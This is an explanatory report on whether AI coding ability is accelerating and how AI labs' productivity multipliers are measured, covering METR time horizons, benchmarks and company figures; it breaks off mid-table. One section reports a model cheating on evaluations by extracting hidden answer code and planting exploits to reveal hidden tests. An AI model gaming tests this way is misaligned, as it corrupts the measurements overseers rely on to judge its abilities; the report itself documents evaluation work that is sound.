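# Whether AI coding ability can keep accelerating, and how to measure the productivity gains AI labs claim from their own models

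## Coding agents and the meaning of a productivity multiplier

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. The companies that sell the leading agents also use them to build their next AI models, and some say their engineers now produce several times as much as before. They usually express this as a productivity multiplier, which is how many times more a person or team produces with AI than without it, so 1x means no change. These multipliers matter because if AI speeds up AI development, each generation of models could arrive sooner after the last, and progress could keep accelerating. But a multiplier can describe lines of code, finished programs or research results, and a large multiplier for lines of code is weak evidence about research.

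### From suggested lines to agents that run for hours

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) sorts AI coding tools into two generations by who operates the computer. First-generation tools propose text, such as a completion or a snippet, which the developer must read, adapt, insert and run. Second-generation tools open and edit files themselves, run commands and tests, read the error messages and try again, while the developer specifies the job and verifies the result.

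The first generation became widely known in June 2021, when the code-hosting platform GitHub (2021) previewed Copilot, an assistant that completed "whole lines or entire functions" as a programmer typed. ChatGPT added conversation in November 2022, so a developer could describe a function in English and paste in the answer. During 2023, several open-source projects ran chat models in a loop with access to files, but the models were too weak for this to work well. According to Quispe and Xu, no widely used tool supported delegation before March 2024, when the commercial agent Devin and the open-source SWE-agent appeared within weeks of each other. Mass-market agents followed between November 2024 and June 2025. The code editors Cursor and Windsurf added agent modes, followed by Copilot, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released their own agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI).

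In practice, an agent differs because it works in a loop. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* lists the steps as plan, edit the code, run the tests, observe the results, repair the failures, update the notes, and repeat. Each pass gives the model feedback on whether its last edit worked, and the files on disk serve as its memory. In OpenAI's example, an agent started from an empty project and worked on a design tool for about 25 hours without interruption. OpenAI called the run an experiment and said the result was not production-ready. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a larger trial at Cursor, in which hundreds of agents worked on a single project, with runs that lasted weeks. A prototype from the Chinese developer DeepSeek watches developers' group chats and suggests fixes without being asked, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding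 agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026).

These running times are easy to confuse with the length of task a model can handle, which Osmani's *Long-running Agents* treats separately. An agent might spend 25 hours on something a good engineer would finish in an afternoon, or do a week of human work in 20 minutes. The usual measure of ability, the time horizon, is therefore based on human time. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

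### How a code change reaches users

A code change begins with a request, such as a bug report or a proposal for a new feature. Under the procedure in GitHub's *About pull requests*, an engineer (or now an agent) first creates a branch, a line of work separate from the main codebase, and saves each step there as a commit. The engineer then opens a pull request to propose adding the commits to the shared codebase. Automated checks run the tests, try to build the program and scan for security faults. Colleagues read the changed lines, comment and ask for corrections. Once the checks pass and the reviewers approve, somebody merges the change. Users get it only when the team releases a new version, and some teams require further tests or manual approval before a release.

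Each stage of this path produces something to count, and a published figure may come from any of them. Lines of code, commits and merged pull requests all measure activity. In *EngThrive*, an account of how Microsoft measures its developers' productivity, Houck, Bozarth and colleagues (2026) warn against treating such counts as outcomes. They prefer to measure the time from first planning an idea to delivering it to customers. A team that merges pull requests quickly can still be slow by that measure if nobody has settled the requirements or if finished work waits for sign-off. Counts also depend on how changes are divided, so an agent that splits one change into five pull requests raises the count fivefold without producing more software.

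### Six links from ability to economic use

The claims and counterclaims about AI coding concern different points on one chain:

model ability → time per task → code produced → finished software → research progress → use in the economy

A gain at one stage may not carry over to the next. A model may be able to do a task without saving any time, because writing the instructions and checking the answer can take as long as doing the task by hand. An engineer who does save time may spend it on something other than code. If engineers produce more code, it may pile up waiting for review. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human review has become a new bottleneck at the company. Pass-through is the share of a gain in coding activity that reaches a final result, such as finished software or sales.

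Better software speeds up research only to the extent that software was the bottleneck. Somebody still has to choose the experiments, and the experiments need computing power, so Amdahl's law applies: speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. The final step is subject to adoption lag, the delay between a technology becoming able to do a job and people using it widely and well. Gains can also grow along the way, for instance when a cheap tool makes possible an experiment that nobody would otherwise have tried. The size of the gain at each step is a separate empirical question.

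### Time ratios and output ratios

There are two ways to compute a multiplier. The time ratio is the time a fixed piece of work takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. The output ratio is what a person or team produces with AI in a fixed period divided by what they would have produced without it. Reports often give a percentage instead, and the equivalent multiplier can be surprising.

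| Reported change | Calculation | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 19% more time | 1 ÷ 1.19 | 0.84x |
| 18% less time | 1 ÷ 0.82 | 1.22x |
| 50% less time | 1 ÷ 0.50 | 2x |
| 80% less time | 1 ÷ 0.20 | 5x |
| 90% less time | 1 ÷ 0.10 | 10x |
| 50% more output | 1.50 ÷ 1 | 1.5x |

Halving the time doubles the output, so "50% less time" is a much bigger claim than "50% more output". Going from 80% to 90% less time raises the multiplier from 5x to 10x, so when the savings are large, a small error in estimating them becomes a large error in the multiplier.

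The two ratios agree when an engineer does the same kind of work for the same hours and to the same standard. An engineer who fixes each bug in half the time, for example, fixes twice as many in a week. The ratios differ when the work changes or when the unit of output is a poor measure of what people want. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8x as much code per day, measured in lines, in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

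That figure also compares two dates, which is weaker than measuring uplift, the gain that AI causes. Uplift is measured against the same work in the same period without AI. Between 2024 and 2026 a company can also change its staff, tools and projects, and a before-and-after ratio includes the effects of those changes.

### Why the choice of tasks matters

Productivity gains would be hard to measure even with perfect timing, because people who have AI choose different work. Suppose an engineer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on task A and 30 hours on task B. AI makes task A ten times faster and does nothing for task B. The engineer notices that A now takes much less time and moves to 20 hours on each.

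| | Speed-up | Old workload, without AI | Old workload, with AI | New workload, with AI | New workload, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 10x | 10 hours | 1 hour | 20 hours | 200 hours |
| Task B | 1x | 30 hours | 30 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Total | | 40 hours | 31 hours | 40 hours | 220 hours |

The gain is 40 ÷ 31, or 1.29x, on the old workload and 220 ÷ 40, or 5.5x, on the new one. Both are valid time ratios for the same person and the same tool, but neither measures the increase in the value of the week's work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, calls the three quantities uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. It argues that, under some simplifying assumptions, uplift in value lies between the other two (METR, 2026).

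The argument compares the work the engineer chose with the work the engineer could have done instead. With AI, the old workload takes 31 hours, so in 40 hours the engineer could have done 1.29 times as much of it in the old proportions. The engineer preferred the new workload, so it must be worth at least 1.29 times the old one. Before AI, the new workload would have taken 220 hours, so in 40 hours the engineer could have done 40/220 of it, but preferred the old workload. The old workload was therefore worth at least 40/220 of the new one, so the new one is worth at most 5.5 times the old.

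This is a known result about price indices, which A. A. Konüs proved in 1924 for the cost of living. A statistician can measure the change in the cost of living by pricing either last year's shopping basket or this year's in both years, and the true change falls between the two results. Prices in that proof correspond to the engineer's hours here. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) lists the conditions the proof needs. The person must divide a fixed amount of time so as to get the most value from it, and doubling every output must double the total value.

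Where between 1.29x and 5.5x the truth lies depends on how readily one task can stand in for the other. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives a formula for the overall gain:

gain = ((1 − s) + s × β^(ε − 1))^(1 ÷ (ε − 1))

Here s is the share of time that went to the faster task before AI, β is its speed-up, and ε is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly people shift towards a task when it takes less time. We can infer ε from the shift in hours. The engineer used to spend a third as long on A as on B and now spends the same time on each, so the ratio of A to B has tripled. In this model, that increase equals β^(ε − 1), so if β is 10, ε is about 1.48. The bracket is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 3, or 1.5, and the gain is about 2.3x. Cunningham cautions against assuming a constant elasticity when time savings are large, as they are here, so the 2.3x is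 more an illustration of the method than a measurement.

The larger the speed-up, the wider the gap between the two bounds. In METR's example, an engineer splits the day evenly between documents and pull requests, both before and after AI. If AI doubles the speed of pull requests, the bounds are 1.33x and 1.5x, which is close enough for most purposes. If it makes them five times faster, the bounds are 1.67x and 3x. The gap is most extreme for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which a person takes on only because AI has made them easy. One *Formal Uplift* author began building personal apps with Claude Code, each of which would once have taken him months and now takes minutes. He had written almost none before, which is evidence that they were worth little to him relative to the effort. For tasks like these, uplift on new tasks can exceed the gain in value by any factor.

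A multiplier computed only from tasks given to an agent is also biased upward, because people delegate the tasks where they expect it to help most. In an analysis of agent transcripts from February, METR (2026) therefore treats the time savings on such tasks as a soft upper bound on a worker's true uplift. For the same reason, in its survey of technical workers from February to April 2026, METR (2026) asks separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more the work is worth to the worker, the team or its leadership). A researcher who builds an interactive dashboard in ten minutes has worked far faster but may have added little value. Time savings can also understate the gain if AI makes more valuable work possible.

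The bounds can fail. People allocate their time by how much they believe AI helps, and they may be wrong. They may use an agent that makes them less productive today so they can learn how to use it, or they may have little incentive to maximise what their employer values. METR notes that if these effects are large enough, the bounds could reverse, so that uplift is lower on new tasks than on old ones.

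### Exponential growth and acceleration

Suppose the longest task an agent can manage takes a skilled person one hour, and this length doubles every six months. After two years it is 16 hours. This is steady exponential growth, even though the first six months added one hour and the last six added eight, because the length multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. On a logarithmic scale it makes a straight line. In this field, growth accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter, which bends the line upwards.

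A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. Anthropic means acceleration in this strict sense when it writes that the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can reliably complete has fallen from about seven months to about four. But if the doubling time then stayed at four months, there would be one burst of acceleration followed by ordinary exponential growth at a higher rate. Anthropic also concedes that its exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves, which look exponential early on and later flatten.

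A productivity multiplier affects acceleration in the same way. If AI progress doubles every eight months, and AI then makes the whole research process permanently twice as fast, the doubling time falls to four months and stays there, provided new ideas get no harder to find. It keeps falling only if the multiplier keeps rising, or if staff and computing power grow faster than before. Acceleration is self-sustaining when each gain in AI ability speeds up research enough to keep progress accelerating without faster growth in staff or computing power.

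## How AI coding ability is measured and whether its growth has sped up

Anthropic relies on METR's measurements of time horizon for its claim that the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four. Those measurements are good evidence that coding ability has grown faster since about 2024 than before. They are much weaker evidence that growth is still speeding up, because by early 2026 METR had few tasks left that the best models could not do.

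### From human working time to a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Every task has an automatic scoring method.

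METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions as the models, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. If METR has no usable human time for a task, someone estimates one. The original study used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work.

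Each model then attempts each task about eight times, using software that lets it run commands and edit files. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR describes the fall with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a person. METR fits h and b separately for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1 ÷ b), which is always shorter than h.

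When the slope b is shallow, a handful of tasks can change the measured time horizon a lot. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates of that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These imply a shallow slope of about 0.58. On a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, the model should still succeed 40% of the time. Raising its success rate near the horizon by five percentage points would lengthen the horizon by about 40%, or nearly two hours.

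Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 166 to 240 days.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that a graph of 50% success shows little about reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. This is a good objection to reading the horizon as the length of job a company could safely hand over, but it matters less for the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled in 204 days, almost the same time as the 50% horizons.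 Nobody has a comparable trend for 99% success, because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

METR's human testers also come to each task without context, as a new hire would, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do whatever an experienced engineer does in two hours. When METR tried the method on some of its own pull requests, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The model's 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average, and its results vary from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker that it updates with new models, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

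Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark because the tasks are contrived and the human sample is small and biased. But if every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would not change. A bias that varies with task length would change the doubling time, and this is a real concern because the longest tasks have the least reliable timings.

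### Calculating a doubling time

In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days later in November, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That 5.33-fold increase is about 2.42 doublings, or one every 113 days.

That looks like strong evidence of acceleration against the earlier 207 days. But a calculation from two models depends heavily on which two:

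| Starting model | Horizon | Days until Claude Opus 4.5 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 986 | 151 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes | 273 | 113 days |
| o3 (April 2025) | 121 minutes | 222 | 158 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes | 109 | 188 days |

Moving the starting point by less than two months, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, adds 45 days to the estimated doubling time. The uncertainty in each model's time horizon matters even more. METR's 95% interval is 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. The doubling time is 61 days if Claude 3.7 Sonnet is at the bottom of its interval and Opus 4.5 is at the top, and 401 days if the reverse is true.

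Those extremes exaggerate the uncertainty, because the errors tend to move together. If METR happened to choose tasks that are unusually easy for AI, all the horizons would come out too long. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon. A fit through many models is therefore better than a calculation from two, and METR has published several:

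| Models in the fit | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 tasks | Growth per year on 1.1 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

The first row differs slightly from the original paper's 207 days because it includes later models. It also uses the original estimates for the three oldest models in both columns.

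The doubling time is shorter for later starting dates, as it would be if growth had accelerated. But changing the task suite also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023, from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and therefore reflect a slightly different trend. The 89-day estimate is the shortest and the least reliable, since it uses the fewest models and METR gives no confidence interval for it.

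Measuring progress by how long tasks take humans may also have made it look faster in 2024 than it was. METR assumes that each doubling of that time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) relaxed that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's estimate for GPT-4o, from May 2024, was 5 or 6 minutes, so a trend that begins in 2024 includes most of this easier range.

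Anthropic's examples suggest that growth sped up once but did not keep accelerating. Anthropic gives horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The horizon doubled about 4.5 times in the first year, or once every 2.7 months, and three times in the second, or once every four months. If we use METR's figure of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the doubling times are 3.1 and 3.3 months. All of these are much shorter than seven months, but the doubling time does not shrink in the second year with either figure.

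### The shortage of long tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours. METR timed people on just five of the 31 and estimated how long the rest would take. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) said even the expanded suite was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of the tasks.

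Claude Opus 4.6 was released that month. METR's estimate for it was about 12 hours, more than twice its estimate for Opus 4.5, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she does not take the specific number literally. The journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact.

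On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting software, which had penalised steep curves and so made every fitted curve a little too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made growth look faster than it was. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If it cut Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the 113-day doubling time would rise to 130 days.

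Later in March, METR (2026) examined how much other reasonable choices would change the results, with Opus 4.6 as the most sensitive case:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 12 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
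| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, better results on short tasks counterintuitively produce a shorter horizon. A strong model occasionally fails a very easy task, and the whole fitted curve has to be shallower to account for those failures. With few long tasks to constrain the other end, the curve then crosses 50% too far to the right, which overstates the horizon.

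Private tasks are those whose text METR has not published. The fall when the public tasks are dropped could mean that the model had seen them in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR suspects that the fall mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result. The adjustment for errors in task lengths is meant to address the fact that METR's length estimates can easily be off by a factor of three or four, and that the tasks that appear longest are more likely to have been overestimated. METR warns that the size of this adjustment is very uncertain.

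All of these results lie within the original confidence interval, and most are shorter than the published figure. The less favourable analyses weaken the claim that growth was still speeding up in early 2026, but leave the claim that it had sped up since the early 2020s mostly intact. Opus 4.6 came out 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, the doubling time between the two models was about 97 days. If it was only 5 hours 20 minutes, the doubling time was about 143 days, still well below the long-run figure of 196 days.

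In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, with a reported time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR now warns on the tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### Three horizons for one model

By June, the result depended less on the curve than on what METR counted as success. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

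| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | — |

On the first count, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Opus 4.6, and on the third it is more than 20 times ahead. Counting an attempt that ended in cheating as a failure can understate ability, because the model might have succeeded honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding these attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

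METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable for a safety assessment, but because the judgment relies on the trend, it cannot be used to test whether the trend has changed.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and presented tests of public models on work relevant to AI research. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Newsroom America's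 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article about the update.

### A second measure of the trend

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index covers more than coding, but it is a useful check on METR's trend because it does not depend on one set of tasks. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score had risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the index has risen steadily since the 2024 speed-up.

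*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives a rule of thumb for comparing the index with time horizons. Among the models METR tested, about five index points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. A rise of 15 points a year therefore corresponds to a doubling every four months, and the rise of about eight points a year before April 2024 corresponds to one every seven and a half months. These doubling times are close to Anthropic's four and seven months. The agreement favours a single change of pace in 2024, though it is not fully independent because the conversion comes from the same models as METR's trend.

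Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, show evidence of a second change. Using the company's internal version of Epoch's index, METR found that the models' scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

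Some of this may come from the baseline, since METR cautions that the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it favours tasks that are easy to check. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's faster rise in the public record came from catching up with its rivals. Outsiders can't settle the matter because, as METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The available evidence makes a doubling of pace at one company credible, but it doesn't show a doubling across the frontier as a whole.

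### Passing tests and writing acceptable code

SWE-bench was the standard test of AI coding for several years. A model receives an open-source codebase and a real bug report, and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. SWE-bench Verified includes only problems that are clearly specified and that a program can check. Anthropic notes that models went from scores in the low single digits to saturating SWE-bench in two years.

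*SWE-bench Verified* is saturated, so it cannot distinguish a good model from a better one. It also has flaws that make its scores hard to interpret. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which models often failed. At least 59.4% of those problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The bad tests lower scores, while exposure in training raises them by letting a model recall an answer instead of working it out. A rising score near the top could therefore mean that models were programming better or that they remembered more. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability, and Epoch AI has rated it flawed since September.

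SWE-bench also shows how much the measured growth rate depends on the test. Kwa and colleagues applied their time-horizon method to SWE-bench Verified and found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspected that the difference came from SWE-bench's time estimates, which assumed an engineer who already knew the codebase and may have understated how long an outsider would need for the easier problems. If the estimates for easier problems are too short, models' progress from easy to hard problems looks faster than it was.

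Even sound tests check only part of what a maintainer, the person responsible for a codebase, looks for before merging a change. A patch can pass every test and still duplicate existing code or be too confusing to build on. METR reports in its tracker that agents perform substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole rather than by an automatic test. Measures that rely on automatic tests therefore tend to overstate how much of an agent's work is ready to use.

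Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether a resource is limited. Models did worse on the messier tasks, even after allowing for task length, but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner ones. This is only modest evidence that growth is about as fast on realistic work, because even the messiest tasks were tidier than most real projects.

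### Anthropic's code-optimisation test

Anthropic gives every new model a test that leaves more room for scores to rise. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speed-up over the starting code in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x by April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

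The 52x figure is how many times faster the finished program runs than the program Anthropic supplied, so it depends on how inefficient the original was. It is not a productivity multiplier. In a footnote, Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training and advises readers not to anchor on the absolute number. Code that engineers have already tuned for months would leave much less room for improvement.

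Comparisons between models on the same code are more informative, and a rise from 3x to 52x in eleven months is large. But there is no natural scale for how much ability each increase represents. Doubling from 3x to 6x might take one obvious change and doubling from 26x to 52x several difficult ones, or the reverse. The test shows that Claude became much better at improving a program against a fixed measure of success, but not whether that ability grew faster in 2026 than in 2025. It also leaves out the choice of what to optimise.

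### Success on real research tasks at OpenAI

The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents succeed at the work OpenAI's researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Naam uses this data to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts that extrapolate from it greatly overstate what AI can do. By his calculation, the 80% horizon for agents at OpenAI, meaning the length of task they complete 80% of the time, is only about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts it upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He gets about nine minutes for Google. Estimates of the 80% horizon that convert index scores into METR's units are 33 times longer than his OpenAI figure. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon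 grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predict.

OpenAI's headline numbers show a doubling of success in seven months, which sounds like the opposite. The two accounts can be reconciled by fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two bands, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours):

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
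| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to the trend on METR's tasks, while the implied 80% horizon would take about a year and a half to double. These estimates are rough because they rest on only two bands, and the 80% estimate is rougher still because it extends the curve far below the shortest task in the data. But they suggest that Naam is right about reliable work and that his conclusion does not hold for the 50% measure. The two horizons grew together on METR's tasks. Inside OpenAI they seem to have grown at different rates, perhaps because some short tasks fail for reasons that have little to do with length, such as an unclear request.

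The 33-fold gap in level may also partly reflect different meanings of an hour. METR counts the hours of a person new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know their code, each of their hours could correspond to many of METR's. The 5 to 18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers would reduce the gap to a factor of roughly two to seven, but that range comes from a small set of METR's own pull requests and may not apply to OpenAI. Naam acknowledges a difference of up to tenfold from this cause but argues that the discrepancy is too large for it to explain.

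Success rates also vary widely by type of work. OpenAI gives 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication and 58% for analysis between August and October. The average can therefore rise just because researchers delegate more of the tasks that agents do well. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Conversely, if researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder problems of the same length, the success rate will understate how much the agents have improved.

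## What AI labs report about their own productivity

OpenAI's success rates cover individual tasks. To show that its workforce has become more productive, a company has to count what its employees produce or ask them about it, and most of the detailed figures of this kind come from Anthropic. They range from 1.5x to more than 45x, partly because Anthropic's models improved between the earliest figure and the latest, and partly because the figures count different things. They are good evidence that Anthropic's engineers produce several times as much code as in 2024 and that Claude is a major reason, but much weaker evidence about the increase in useful work. The most relevant estimate of that increase comes from a March 2026 poll of research staff. The median answer was about 4x, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

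### The share of code that AI writes

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic measured this itself by identifying which lines merged into its production code came from Claude. Its leaders had publicly given a figure of 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. The company calls the 80% conservative because its system misses some lines Claude wrote and because the remainder includes code that other programs generated automatically.

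Anthropic later gave a higher figure in the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. It said Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard. The prospectus does not define a contribution, Infobae reports, so it could be a line, a single change or a set of changes. It also does not make clear how much of the generated code reaches production without human edits. The share may have risen from 80% to 90% over the summer, or Anthropic may have counted something different.

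Google's figure of 75% is hard to compare with either of these. A comparison would be fair only if both companies counted the same kind of code, treated accepted autocomplete suggestions the same way, and used the same rule for crediting lines that Claude or Gemini drafted and an engineer then edited.

Even a perfectly measured share says nothing about speed. Suppose AI writes a share s of the code, and people still write h times as much by hand as they did before AI. The handwritten part is 1 − s of the new total, so:

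total code compared with before = h ÷ (1 − s)

With a 90% share, the result depends entirely on h:

| Handwritten code, compared with before AI | Total code at a 90% AI share |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5x |
| 10% | 1x |
| 40% | 4x |
| 100% | 10x |

In the second row, AI has replaced 90% of the typing and the team produces as much code as before. The team may have saved time, or it may have spent that time writing instructions and checking the results.

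The formula is more useful in reverse, as a check on Anthropic's other figures. If engineers merge 8x as many lines as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of them, the remaining 20% comes to 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. With the prospectus's figures of 45x and 90%, the remainder would be 4.5 times the 2024 total. Engineers who mostly direct and review Claude's work are unlikely to write that much by hand, and one employee quoted by Anthropic had not written any code for about five months. Most of the remainder is probably automatically generated code or code by Claude that the company failed to attribute to it. If so, people write even less of the code than the published shares imply, and the totals include a lot of code that nobody wrote in the usual sense.

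### Code per engineer

Anthropic's earliest and smallest count is a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code (Anthropic, 2025). Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports a study of Anthropic's workforce, published in October 2026, in which commits per engineer rose about 5.1x between December 2025 and May 2026. The other two counts, 8x and more than 45x, both compare 2026 with 2024.

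| Multiple per engineer | What Anthropic counted | Period | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
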